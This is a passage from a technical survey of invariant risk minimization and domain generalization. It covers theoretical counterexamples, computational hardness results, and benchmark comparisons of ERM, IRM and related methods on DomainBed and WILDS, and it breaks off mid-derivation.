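$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min\{\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\}/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 environmental features and $\epsilon = 1.5$, this is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. The IRM penalty shrinks with $p_\epsilon^2$, while on the rare inputs outside the balls the predictor gains from ERM's lower loss. With enough environmental features, the objective can therefore rank it above the truly invariant predictor.

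Now suppose that the environmental mean of a new environment satisfies

$$\|\mu_{\text{new}} - y\mu_e\| \ge (\sqrt{\epsilon}+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$$

for every training environment and both labels. If $\delta$ is large enough, nearly all the new samples fall outside the balls, and the predictor treats them as ERM would. If the link between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, and ERM's classifier was reasonably predictive in each training environment, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that shrinks rapidly as $\delta$ grows.

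This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find a network that switches rules at the edge of a ball. No objective computed only from training data could reliably distinguish this predictor from the invariant one, so the problem is hardly specific to IRM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that the construction also relies on environments that barely overlap. In Colored MNIST, red and green digits of every kind occur in all three environments, so the predictor has no separate region in which to switch rules.

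### Two bits in place of an image

IRMv1 can fail even when the environments overlap completely. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a counterexample that reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, $X_1$ for the digit and $X_2$ for the colour, each equal to $1$ or $-1$. The label $Y$ takes the same two values with equal probability. The digit bit differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit differs from it with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. Unlike in the original Colored MNIST, the digit predicts the label better than the colour does in training.

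Let $a$ be the model's output when both bits are 1, and $b$ its output when the digit bit is 1 and the colour bit is $-1$. By symmetry, it is enough to consider models that output $-a$ and $-b$ when both bits change sign. With squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when $\mathbb E[f^2] = \mathbb E[fY]$, which here means

$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9-\beta)\,a + (\beta-0.1)\,b.$$

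Both sides are linear in $\beta$. If they are equal at two values of $\beta$, they are equal at all of them, and the terms containing $\beta$ must match separately. Matching those terms gives $0.8(b^2-a^2) = b-a$, so either $a=b$ or $a+b=1.25$. The remaining terms then leave four solutions for $(a,b)$:

$$(0,0), \quad (0.8,\,0.8), \quad (0.956,\,0.294), \quad (0.294,\,0.956).$$

The first two ignore colour, and they are the only ones that the original IRM constraint allows. The other two use colour but incur no IRMv1 penalty, because scaling all their outputs up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. If each output could be adjusted separately, the best adjustments would differ between environments, but IRMv1 tests only the scaling.

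| Predictor | $(a, b)$ | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.25$ | Loss at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.938, 0.446) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited penalty weight | (0.956, 0.294) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 selects the third predictor because it has the lowest training loss of the four. As the penalty weight rises from zero, the solution moves steadily from ERM's predictor to this one and relies more on colour. Adding training environments doesn't help if their average $\beta$ stays below about 0.28, since all four predictors have zero penalty at every $\beta$.

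The failure harms the model's confidence but not its accuracy. All three predictors in the table give the answer that the digit bit indicates, so they are right 90% of the time even in the test environment. Neural networks trained on a version of Colored MNIST with the same probabilities had about the same test loss with IRMv1 as with ERM over 100 random settings. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer when the network processed the digit and the colour separately.

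Even the original IRM objective can select a poor predictor when more than one is invariant. In another example from the same paper, the inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ take the values $-1$, 0 and 1, and $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are both invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, and the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$ and determines how often $X_2$ is zero. If the training environments all have negative $\theta$, IRM selects the second because its loss is slightly lower. In new environments, that predictor's loss can approach 0.50, the same as always predicting zero.

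With finite data, sampling noise makes exact invariance nearly impossible. In one calculation, IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty finds the correct predictor from three two-bit environments. When their probabilities are changed by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling noise, its only solution is to predict zero for every input. The penalty weight therefore has to be large enough to discourage the use of colour, but not so large that accidental differences between samples rule out the correct predictor.

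### Shifts for which IRM has an advantage

The amount of data each method needs is the subject of *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. Under covariate shift, both methods converge to the right predictor. Let $\mathcal H$ be a finite set of candidate predictors that includes the right one, and let $L$ be a bound on the loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, ERM comes within $\nu$ of the lowest possible average loss if it has more than

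$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

examples. For IRM, when $\mathcal H$ is large, the bound is the same with 4 in place of 2. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 4% more data. These are upper bounds on what each method needs, so they don't prove that the needs are equal, but they give no reason to prefer IRM.

IRM has an advantage when the input contains an effect of the label, or a feature that shares a hidden cause with the label. In these cases, ERM converges to the wrong weights even with unlimited data. Under the paper's assumptions, a version of IRM that allows a small violation of the constraint comes within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right weights. The number of examples it needs is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many.

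This guarantee covers linear models and some polynomial ones, provided the environments are diverse and the noise is additive. For a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the number of environments has to grow as $n^p$. The linear theorem excludes the all-zero predictor by assumption, and it doesn't apply to the two-bit counterexample because flipping a sign is not independent additive noise. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in an earlier version of the linear proof, and the corrected paper keeps the main findings.

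Experiments on four variants of Colored MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples, agreed with the theory. In one variant, the labels have no noise, and colour correlates with the digit only because matching pairs are more likely to enter the dataset. ERM and IRM did about equally well under this covariate shift. IRM did better in the other three, in which colour depends on the label, on a hidden cause, or on both. But with a hidden cause, IRM's test error was still 45%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

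Whether IRM is worth trying therefore depends on how the data arose, and the theory predicts little benefit for images that people label by eye.

### Making other quantities equal

Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the gradient penalty with a penalty on the variance of the losses across environments. A strong enough penalty fixes the two-bit problem. In that problem, the loss of any fixed predictor is linear in $\beta$, so a predictor with equal losses at $\beta = 0.2$ and $0.25$ has the same loss at $0.5$. At $\beta = 0.5$, colour carries no information, so the best predictor uses only the digit. That predictor is therefore also the best of those with equal losses.

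But REx fails on Example 1 from the IRM paper, in which $X_1$ is the cause of $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 or 20. The squared error of $aX_1+bX_2$ is

$$\sigma^2\big[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + b^2,$$

which is the same in both environments only if $a=0$ and $b=1$. Requiring equal losses thus selects the effect and discards the cause. IRMv1 gets this example right.

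Huh and Baidya's reciprocal principle reverses the conditioning in IRM. It requires the average output given the label, $\mathbb E[f(X)\mid Y]$, to be the same across environments, whereas IRM requires this of the average label given the output, $\mathbb E[Y \mid f(X)]$. In the two-bit problem, the average output for the positive label is $a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1)$. This stays constant as $\beta$ varies only if $a=b$, so the principle rules out using colour. In Example 1, however, $\mathbb E[X_1\mid Y]=Y/2$ and $\mathbb E[X_2\mid Y]=Y$ at both noise levels, so every linear predictor satisfies the condition, including ERM's.

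Neither method solves the problem of too few environments. In the Gaussian example above, the sum of the three features has the same distribution given the label in both training environments. A predictor that uses this sum has equal losses and equal label-conditioned averages in both, so it passes both tests, but it still fails when the environmental means reverse. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that their results extend to REx and several similar objectives.

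Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, recast the search for an invariant predictor as a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of them all. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the loss in its own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, changing one environment's classifier alone cannot reduce that environment's loss. Ahuja and colleagues proved that the averages at these equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors for any class of classifiers closed under addition and scaling, including many nonlinear classes.

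With a rich enough class, the equilibria would exclude the colour-based solutions that IRMv1 allows in the two-bit problem. The theorem doesn't reduce the number of environments needed or help choose between several invariant predictors. In experiments on several datasets, the method's accuracy was similar to or better than IRM's and varied much less.

Ahuja and colleagues also proved that training a representation can be unnecessary, because playing the game on the raw inputs recovers the same invariant predictors. But the theorem covers only invertible representations, which can't discard any information. If the classifiers are also unrestricted, a single predictor can be optimal in every environment only if $\mathbb E[Y\mid X]$ is the same in all of them. This is the covariate-shift case, in which ERM already converges to the right answer.

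### Versions from 2025 and 2026

A later variant, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025), makes the penalty weight a trainable function of the network's parameters instead of a value chosen by hand. One set of updates adjusts the network to reduce the total objective, and another adjusts the weight to increase the penalty. In the paper's experiments, this variant outperformed the fixed-weight version in most cases.

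When a penalty is never negative, maximizing over its weight pushes the weight towards the largest value allowed, so the result still depends on that limit and on the speed of the updates. No weight can exclude a predictor whose penalty is zero, such as the colour-based one in the two-bit problem.

Their convergence theorem shows that the parameters settle somewhere, but not that they settle at a solution. At step $k$, the updates change each set of parameters by at most $1/k^p$, with $p$ greater than 1. These bounds have a finite sum (about 1.64 for $p=2$), so the parameters have to settle whatever the objective is.

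*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adds an invariance requirement to a different training objective. That objective, maximal coding rate reduction, rewards a representation for spreading out the whole dataset while keeping each class compact. The requirement is that the same coding operator, a matrix derived from the objective, be optimal in all training environments.

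They proved that a representation can meet this requirement, and score arbitrarily close to the best the requirement allows, while using only an unstable feature. If that feature disagrees with the label in 1% of examples in one training environment, 2% in another and 98% in a test environment, the classifier is wrong on 98% of test examples, even though another feature in their model predicts the label perfectly in every environment.

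This failure comes from how Zhou and colleagues translated invariance into the coding framework. The original IRM constraint would rule out the unstable feature here, because the probability of the label given that feature is 99% in one training environment and 98% in the other.

### The computational cost of the search

Finding an invariant predictor may take too long even with enough environments and unlimited data. Invariant causal prediction, for example, takes too long when it has to search every subset of many inputs. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proved that, if a standard conjecture in computer science holds, no algorithm can avoid this kind of difficulty in the worst case.

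A simple version of the problem is to decide, given the exact covariances in two environments, whether some subset of the inputs has best linear weights that are the same in both and not all zero. This has been proved NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size) would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, as is conjectured, no such algorithm exists.

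The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a regression problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of $k$, where each clause requires at least one of three statements to hold. Each clause has seven acceptable combinations of truth values. Gu and colleagues created one input for each clause's every acceptable combination, plus one extra, for $7k+1$ in all.

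In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 1, whichever others are in the subset. In the second, the correlations keep all the weights at 1 only if the subset contains the extra input and exactly one combination for each clause, and none of these combinations contradict each other. Finding an invariant subset therefore solves the puzzle. The problem remains hard even when there is at most one such subset, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many answers.

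Allowing approximate answers doesn't help much. With $d$ inputs, and again assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative squared error below $1/(20d)$ from an invariant solution. A finer construction strengthens this bound to $d^{-\epsilon}$ for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$. By contrast, efficient methods for choosing a small set of useful predictors in ordinary regression can still predict reasonably well when they pick the wrong set.

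The theorem is about subsets of given variables, so it doesn't apply directly to IRM, which looks for new features that combine those variables. It is also a worst-case result, and some structures make the search easy. For example, if the direct causes are uncorrelated in every environment, an algorithm can test the inputs one at a time.

Gu and colleagues used this idea to design a method that adds a penalty to ordinary least squares. For each input, the method considers every subset of at most $k$ inputs that includes that input, and finds the subset whose best predictions vary least between environments. The variation that remains in that subset's predictions sets the penalty on the input. A small $k$ keeps the computation manageable, and increasing the penalty's overall strength moves the solution gradually from ERM towards the causal predictor.

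They tested it with $k=2$ on the daily returns of two property companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group. The inputs were the same-day returns of 99 other large companies and the previous day's returns of all 100. They trained the models on two 100-day periods, tuned them on the next 200 days, and measured $R^2$, the share of variation explained, in the worst of four later 100-day periods. Always predicting zero gives an $R^2$ of 0.

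The new method averaged 0.131 for American Tower and 0.048 for Simon Property Group. The best of the four other methods for American Tower, a causal discovery method called PCMCI+, averaged 0.051, and all four had negative averages for Simon Property Group. The averages come from 100 random subsamples of the same training days, so they don't measure how the new method would perform in other market periods.

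## DomainBed: ordinary training against its rivals

The proofs about IRM don't show how it compares with ERM on real images. By 2020, researchers had published at least thirty methods meant to predict better than ERM in new environments, but they had tested them on different datasets and networks, often without explaining how they chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms under the same conditions. Both had co-written the IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to favour ERM.

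### Seven datasets and three selection rules

DomainBed is a test suite for domain generalization, in which a model trains on labelled data from several environments and then has to predict in another, from which it has seen no data. The suite contains seven image datasets.

| Dataset | Environments | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
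| Rotated MNIST | Six angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Four camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from quick drawings to photos | 586,575 | 345 |

Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expected the environment to affect the relation between image and label, so it's disputed whether the others test for spurious relationships.

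The nine algorithms include ERM, IRM and Group DRO, which gives more weight to environments with larger losses. Four others are designed to make the distribution of features similar across environments. The simplest, CORAL, matches the features' means and covariances, while MMD uses a more general measure of the distance between distributions. The remaining two are Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different environments, and MLDG, which trains the model to adapt from one training environment to another.

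For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each algorithm, including ERM. They then ran the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so that the error bars would reflect luck in the search. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

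They chose among the 20 candidates in three ways:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside a fifth of the data from each training environment, trains on the rest, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the set-aside data from all the training environments together.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** omits each training environment in turn, measures accuracy on the omitted one, and picks the settings with the best average. A new model then trains on all the training environments with those settings.
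- **Oracle selection** picks the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. Only the final network from each run is eligible, which limits how much the search can exploit the test data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark a method, because the test environment is supposed to be unknown. They included it to find out what an algorithm could achieve if someone solved the selection problem.

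### A near tie

The table gives Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's average accuracy over the seven datasets, in per cent.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best rival to ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any model-selection rule. A single dataset can strongly affect these averages. Under training-domain validation, IRM scored lower than ERM mainly because of DomainNet, where it reached 35.7% against ERM's 41.2%. Over the other six datasets, IRM averaged 71.1% and ERM 71.3%. Under oracle selection, IRM's small lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

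A year later, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published an expanded version of the paper with 58,000 trained networks and five more algorithms, including the variance penalty from risk extrapolation. Under training-domain validation, CORAL had the highest average score at 67.5%, compared with 66.6% for ERM, 65.4% for IRM and 64.8% for Group DRO. No improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level, although a test with three repetitions can easily miss a one-point difference.

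They again concluded that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but in their own results CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2% under leave-one-domain-out validation. They advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

A near tie is also less surprising than it looks because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, most of the algorithms have settings under which they behave like ERM. When validation favours those settings, the benchmark is partly comparing ERM with itself. IRM, for example, is practically ordinary training when its penalty weight is very small, and the search drew that weight from a range between 0.1 and 100,000.

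### Why ERM's scores rose

ERM in DomainBed also beat the best results other researchers had published for their own methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported 85.7% for ERM on PACS against a previous best of 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home against 65.5%. By the published version, a newer method called RSC had reached 87.8% on PACS, so they limited the claim to the average over four datasets, where ERM led by 81.9% to 81.6%. When they ran RSC themselves, it scored 85.2% on PACS, slightly below ERM's 85.5%.

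They suspected that ERM had improved because of a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning. (On Rotated MNIST, they also used all the digits instead of the customary 1,000.) Much of the earlier work used the 18-layer image network ResNet-18, whereas DomainBed uses the 50-layer ResNet-50 for everything except the digits. Augmentation means altering the training images at random, here by cropping and flipping them, changing their colours and sometimes removing the colour.

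To separate these effects, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained ERM with each network, with and without augmentation. They attribute 3.7 points to the larger network and 0.5 to augmentation. Those averages include the two datasets of digits, for which they used neither. Over the other five datasets, the larger network adds about 5 points and augmentation a little under 1.

Augmentation helped most on the camera-trap pictures, where it raised the larger network's accuracy from 41.5% to 46.1%, but it lowered accuracy on Office-Home from 67.7% to 66.5%. This fits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's description of augmentation as a way of removing features. Random colour changes discourage a network from relying on colour and lighting, which vary between camera sites, but they also discard information that may be useful elsewhere. Choosing an augmentation therefore means guessing which features are unstable,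 much as Arjovsky and colleagues did when they removed colour from the digits for their grayscale model.

Better tuning and larger networks could help the rivals too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that their result "does not refute prior work", since some competing methods may improve on ERM when implemented with similar care. In the published version, they add that nobody can rigorously prove a claim as broad as "algorithm X does not outperform ERM". Such a claim holds only for particular datasets, networks and search ranges, and readers have to judge how relevant those are.

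### Choosing the model on Colored MNIST

IRM became known for its results on Colored MNIST, but in DomainBed its advantage on that dataset depends on the rule used to select models. With training-domain validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured an accuracy of 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM. With oracle selection, they measured 58.5% for ERM and 70.2% for IRM.

These are averages over three test environments, in which colour disagrees with the label 10%, 20% or 90% of the time. The results for each environment are more informative.

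| Share of test digits whose colour disagrees with the label | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.7 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 20% | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

In the top two rows, the training data include the environment where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. Pooled over the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly only 45% or 50% of the time, so shape is the better cue and ERM learns it without an invariance penalty.

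In the bottom row, which is the original test, IRM did no better than ERM under training-domain validation because this selection rule did not select the networks that had learned shape. The search included many promising settings. On this dataset, a shape classifier can beat a colour classifier on the IRMv1 objective only when the penalty weight exceeds about 19, and about 60% of the search range lies above that.

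It did so because the validation digits come from the two training environments, where colour is the better cue. A perfect shape classifier is ten points less accurate than a colour classifier in validation, but 65 points more accurate in the test. More validation data would only make the rule more likely to choose colour. The same happens with any spurious feature that improves accuracy in every training environment, since validation measures accuracy in those same environments.

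Leave-one-domain-out validation also fails. It tests a setting by training on one of the two training environments and validating on the other. If the reversed environment is held out for testing, colour predicts the label in both training environments, so the rule selects settings that use it. If the reversed environment is in the training data, a network trained on one environment learns to use colour and is then right only 10% or 20% of the time in the other. A network that has learned nothing is right 50% of the time, so the rule selects it instead. In the published version, ERM scored 50.0% and 50.1% in the two cases where the reversed environment was in the training data, presumably because the rule had chosen settings that hardly trained the network.

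How a model is selected matters on natural images too. With ERM on the camera-trap pictures, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained 47.2% accuracy under training-domain validation and 52.7% under oracle selection. Switching from ERM to MMD, the best algorithm under training-domain validation, raised accuracy only to 49.3%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, which IRM lacked when they and their co-authors proposed it.

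Testing each chosen model in several new environments reduces the advantage of using test data to select it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared this oracle selection with ordinary validation on two large datasets. The oracle's advantage was 0.07 to 1.26 points when settings were chosen separately for each test environment, and it shrank by 35% to 79% when one choice had to serve three.

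### Cameras, hospitals and countries

Some of DomainBed's tasks are unrealistic. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect and label a few cartoons. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice.

| Dataset | Task | Difference between training and test data | Measure |
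|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify 182 animal species | New camera traps | F1 score, averaged over species |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumours in tissue samples | New hospital | Average accuracy |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Images from 2016 onwards, after training on images from before 2013 | Accuracy in the worst region |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst case over comments that mention particular demographic groups | Lowest true positive or true negative rate |
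| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

Most of these measures focus on the worst cases because an average can hide them. In a satellite-image example from Koh and colleagues, a model correctly classified 55.3% of the images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa, a region with far fewer training images.

WILDS includes datasets on which ordinary training did much worse after the shift. It excludes several others because accuracy hardly fell, among them object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and sentiment classification across product categories. WILDS therefore measures how well methods cope with shifts that reduce accuracy, but it can't be used to estimate how often real shifts do so.

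The existing methods they tried did not close the gap. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the results from an early version of WILDS with seven datasets. IRM and CORAL did not improve on ERM on any of them, and on the tumour data both were more than ten percentage points less accurate.

A shortage of environments might explain the tumour result, since the data come from only five hospitals, but it is a less convincing explanation for the collection as a whole. Koh and colleagues' wildlife task has training data from more than 200 cameras and their Amazon task has training data from 5,008 reviewers, compared with two training environments in Colored MNIST.

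Zhang and colleagues compared eight algorithms, including ERM, IRM, Group DRO and CORAL, on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. On the X-rays, no method gave a consistent, significant improvement over ERM. They also cite an earlier study of pneumonia detection across four X-ray datasets, in which the game version of IRM improved results only marginally.

They then added artificial spurious features to see when the other methods would begin to help. One was a copy of the correct label, flipped at random with a probability that depended on the environment. In the strongest version, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training environments and for 90% in the test environment, which recreates Colored MNIST with patient data. In the weakest version, the training error rates were 40%, 50% and 60%, so the copy did not predict the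 label on average and ERM could gain little by relying on it.

Some methods beat ERM on the intensive-care data, but only slightly and only when the spurious link was strong. Zhang and colleagues also created datasets in which the difference in illness rates between the sexes varied from site to site. The methods did not produce fairer models than ERM without reducing overall performance.

One of DomainBed's selection rules avoids the trap in Colored MNIST without using test data, by reserving a whole environment for validation. In the experiment with the copied label, the copy is wrong for half of the patients in that environment, so relying on it doesn't help a model there. This assumes that someone knows to look for labelled data from a place more like the one where the model will be used, and can get it.

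### What pretraining contributes

All DomainBed networks except those used on digits began with weights from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A test environment that consists of photographs is therefore not entirely new to them. Yu and colleagues investigated how much this matters by training ERM in two ways, updating either the whole network or only the last layer, which kept the features learned from ImageNet unchanged.

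| Test data | Accuracy, last layer only | Accuracy, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, average | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| VLCS, average | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Terra Incognita, average | 37.6 | 48.1 |
| PACS, photos | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |

On Office-Home, training the whole network made the results slightly worse. The ImageNet features were already good enough, and the training environments added little. On sketches, which look much less like ImageNet's photographs, training the whole network added 31 points. In most cases, the closer the test images were to ImageNet, the better the frozen features did compared with training the whole network.

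Yu and colleagues call this leakage of test information. They recommend the strongest available pretraining for anyone who only wants accurate predictions, since the leakage is a benefit there. It is a problem when comparing algorithms, because a method can score well by preserving the ImageNet features instead of learning what the training environments have in common.

The starting weights can matter far more than the training objective. Yu and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 with ERM on Office-Home from several starting points. It reached 65.5% with weights pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, and between 34.2% and 57.3% with weights from different methods of self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels. Ten algorithms that all started from the weights pretrained on labelled images scored between 64.3% and 70.6%.

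They compared these ten algorithms again using self-supervised weights, which they considered less prone to leakage. The table gives averages over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and another large dataset, NICO++. The last column is for a vision transformer, a more recent type of network.

| Algorithm | ResNet-50, labelled pretraining | ResNet-50, self-supervised | Vision transformer, self-supervised |
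|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| Group DRO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 |

Only SWAD clearly beat ERM in all three comparisons, by 2.0 to 3.3 points. It averages the network's weights over many training steps to find a region where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and it doesn't require anything to be invariant across environments. CORAL beat ERM by 2.1 points with the self-supervised ResNet-50 but by only 0.1 with the transformer. Fishr, an invariance method that had beaten ERM by 0.6 points under DomainBed's usual conditions, scored slightly below ERM with the self-supervised ResNet-50.

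The new runs also suggest that DomainBed underestimated IRM. Yu and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet because they found that the loss was still falling after 5,000. With the ResNet-50, IRM then scored 39.1%, about level with ERM's 39.3%, whereas it was seven points behind in the older results. They also changed the starting weights, so the longer training may not be the only reason IRM caught up. But most of IRM's deficit in the original averages came from DomainNet, and stopping too early may have caused much of it.

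Researchers continued to report gains from new objectives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, describe a network with one branch for features of the object and another for features of the environment, and a penalty that keeps the two statistically independent. They report that it compares favourably with the leading methods on DomainBed. But their full method also randomly alters the style of the training images, a form of augmentation, so a higher score for the full method doesn't show how much the causal penalty contributes.

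## Do the benchmarks test for spurious relationships?

The main reply to the negative results is that DomainBed and WILDS may have shown little gain over ERM because relying on a spurious feature rarely lowers accuracy on their test data. A relationship can weaken a good deal before a model would do better by ignoring it.

Suppose shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment, colour predicts it 90% of the time in training, and their errors are independent. The most accurate rule in training is to follow colour whenever the two disagree, so ERM with enough data learns to use colour alone. If colour is right only 80% of the time in the test environment, it is spurious by definition, but the colour classifier is still five points more accurate than the shape classifier, and it does worse only if colour's accuracy falls below 75%.

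The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three models that differ in how often they side with colour when the cues disagree.

| Model sides with colour | New data from the training environment | Test, colour right 80% of the time | Test, colour right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Half the time | 82.5 | 77.5 | 67.5 |
| Always | 90 | 80 | 60 |

The model with the highest accuracy in the training environment is the best of the three in the first test environment and the worst in the second.

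### Accuracy on the line

Most of the benchmarks that researchers have examined resemble the first case. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They measured each model's accuracy on new data from the training distribution (in-distribution accuracy) and on data from a shifted distribution. They plotted one against the other after applying the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the range from 0 to 100% over the whole number line.

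The points lay close to a straight line. Formally, there is a constant $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f))\big| \le \epsilon.$$

When $a$ is positive, the pattern is called accuracy on the line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set for ImageNet, and 98.4% on the satellite images in WILDS. At new camera-trap sites it explained 88.1% for pretrained models but only 53.6% for models trained from scratch. On several datasets, changing a model's settings, its training time or the amount of training data only moved it along the line. Models still lost accuracy under the shift, often a lot.

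*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many researchers took this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. If the best models scored well because they relied on features that fail after the shift, weaker models that used those features less should outperform the best models after it.

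Miller and his co-authors were more cautious, writing that improving in-distribution accuracy may not be the only way, or the best way, to improve accuracy under shift. They also found an exception in Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance level) and 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

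### When a test can expose a spurious feature

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the pattern to the benchmarks. It calls a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still generalizes well to the test data. Stanford HAI's article about the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated. But if a second hospital treats and X-rays its patients in the same way, the model will also score well there, so a test at that hospital will not reveal the problem.

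Salaudeen, Chiou and their co-authors derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes one such condition, which is that the shift reverses the spurious correlation or sufficiently lowers its signal-to-noise ratio.

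A small Gaussian example shows where the threshold comes from. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A stable feature has mean $y$ and variance 1 everywhere. A spurious feature has the same mean and variance in training, but its mean in the test environment is $my$. ERM adds the two features together, and its test accuracy is

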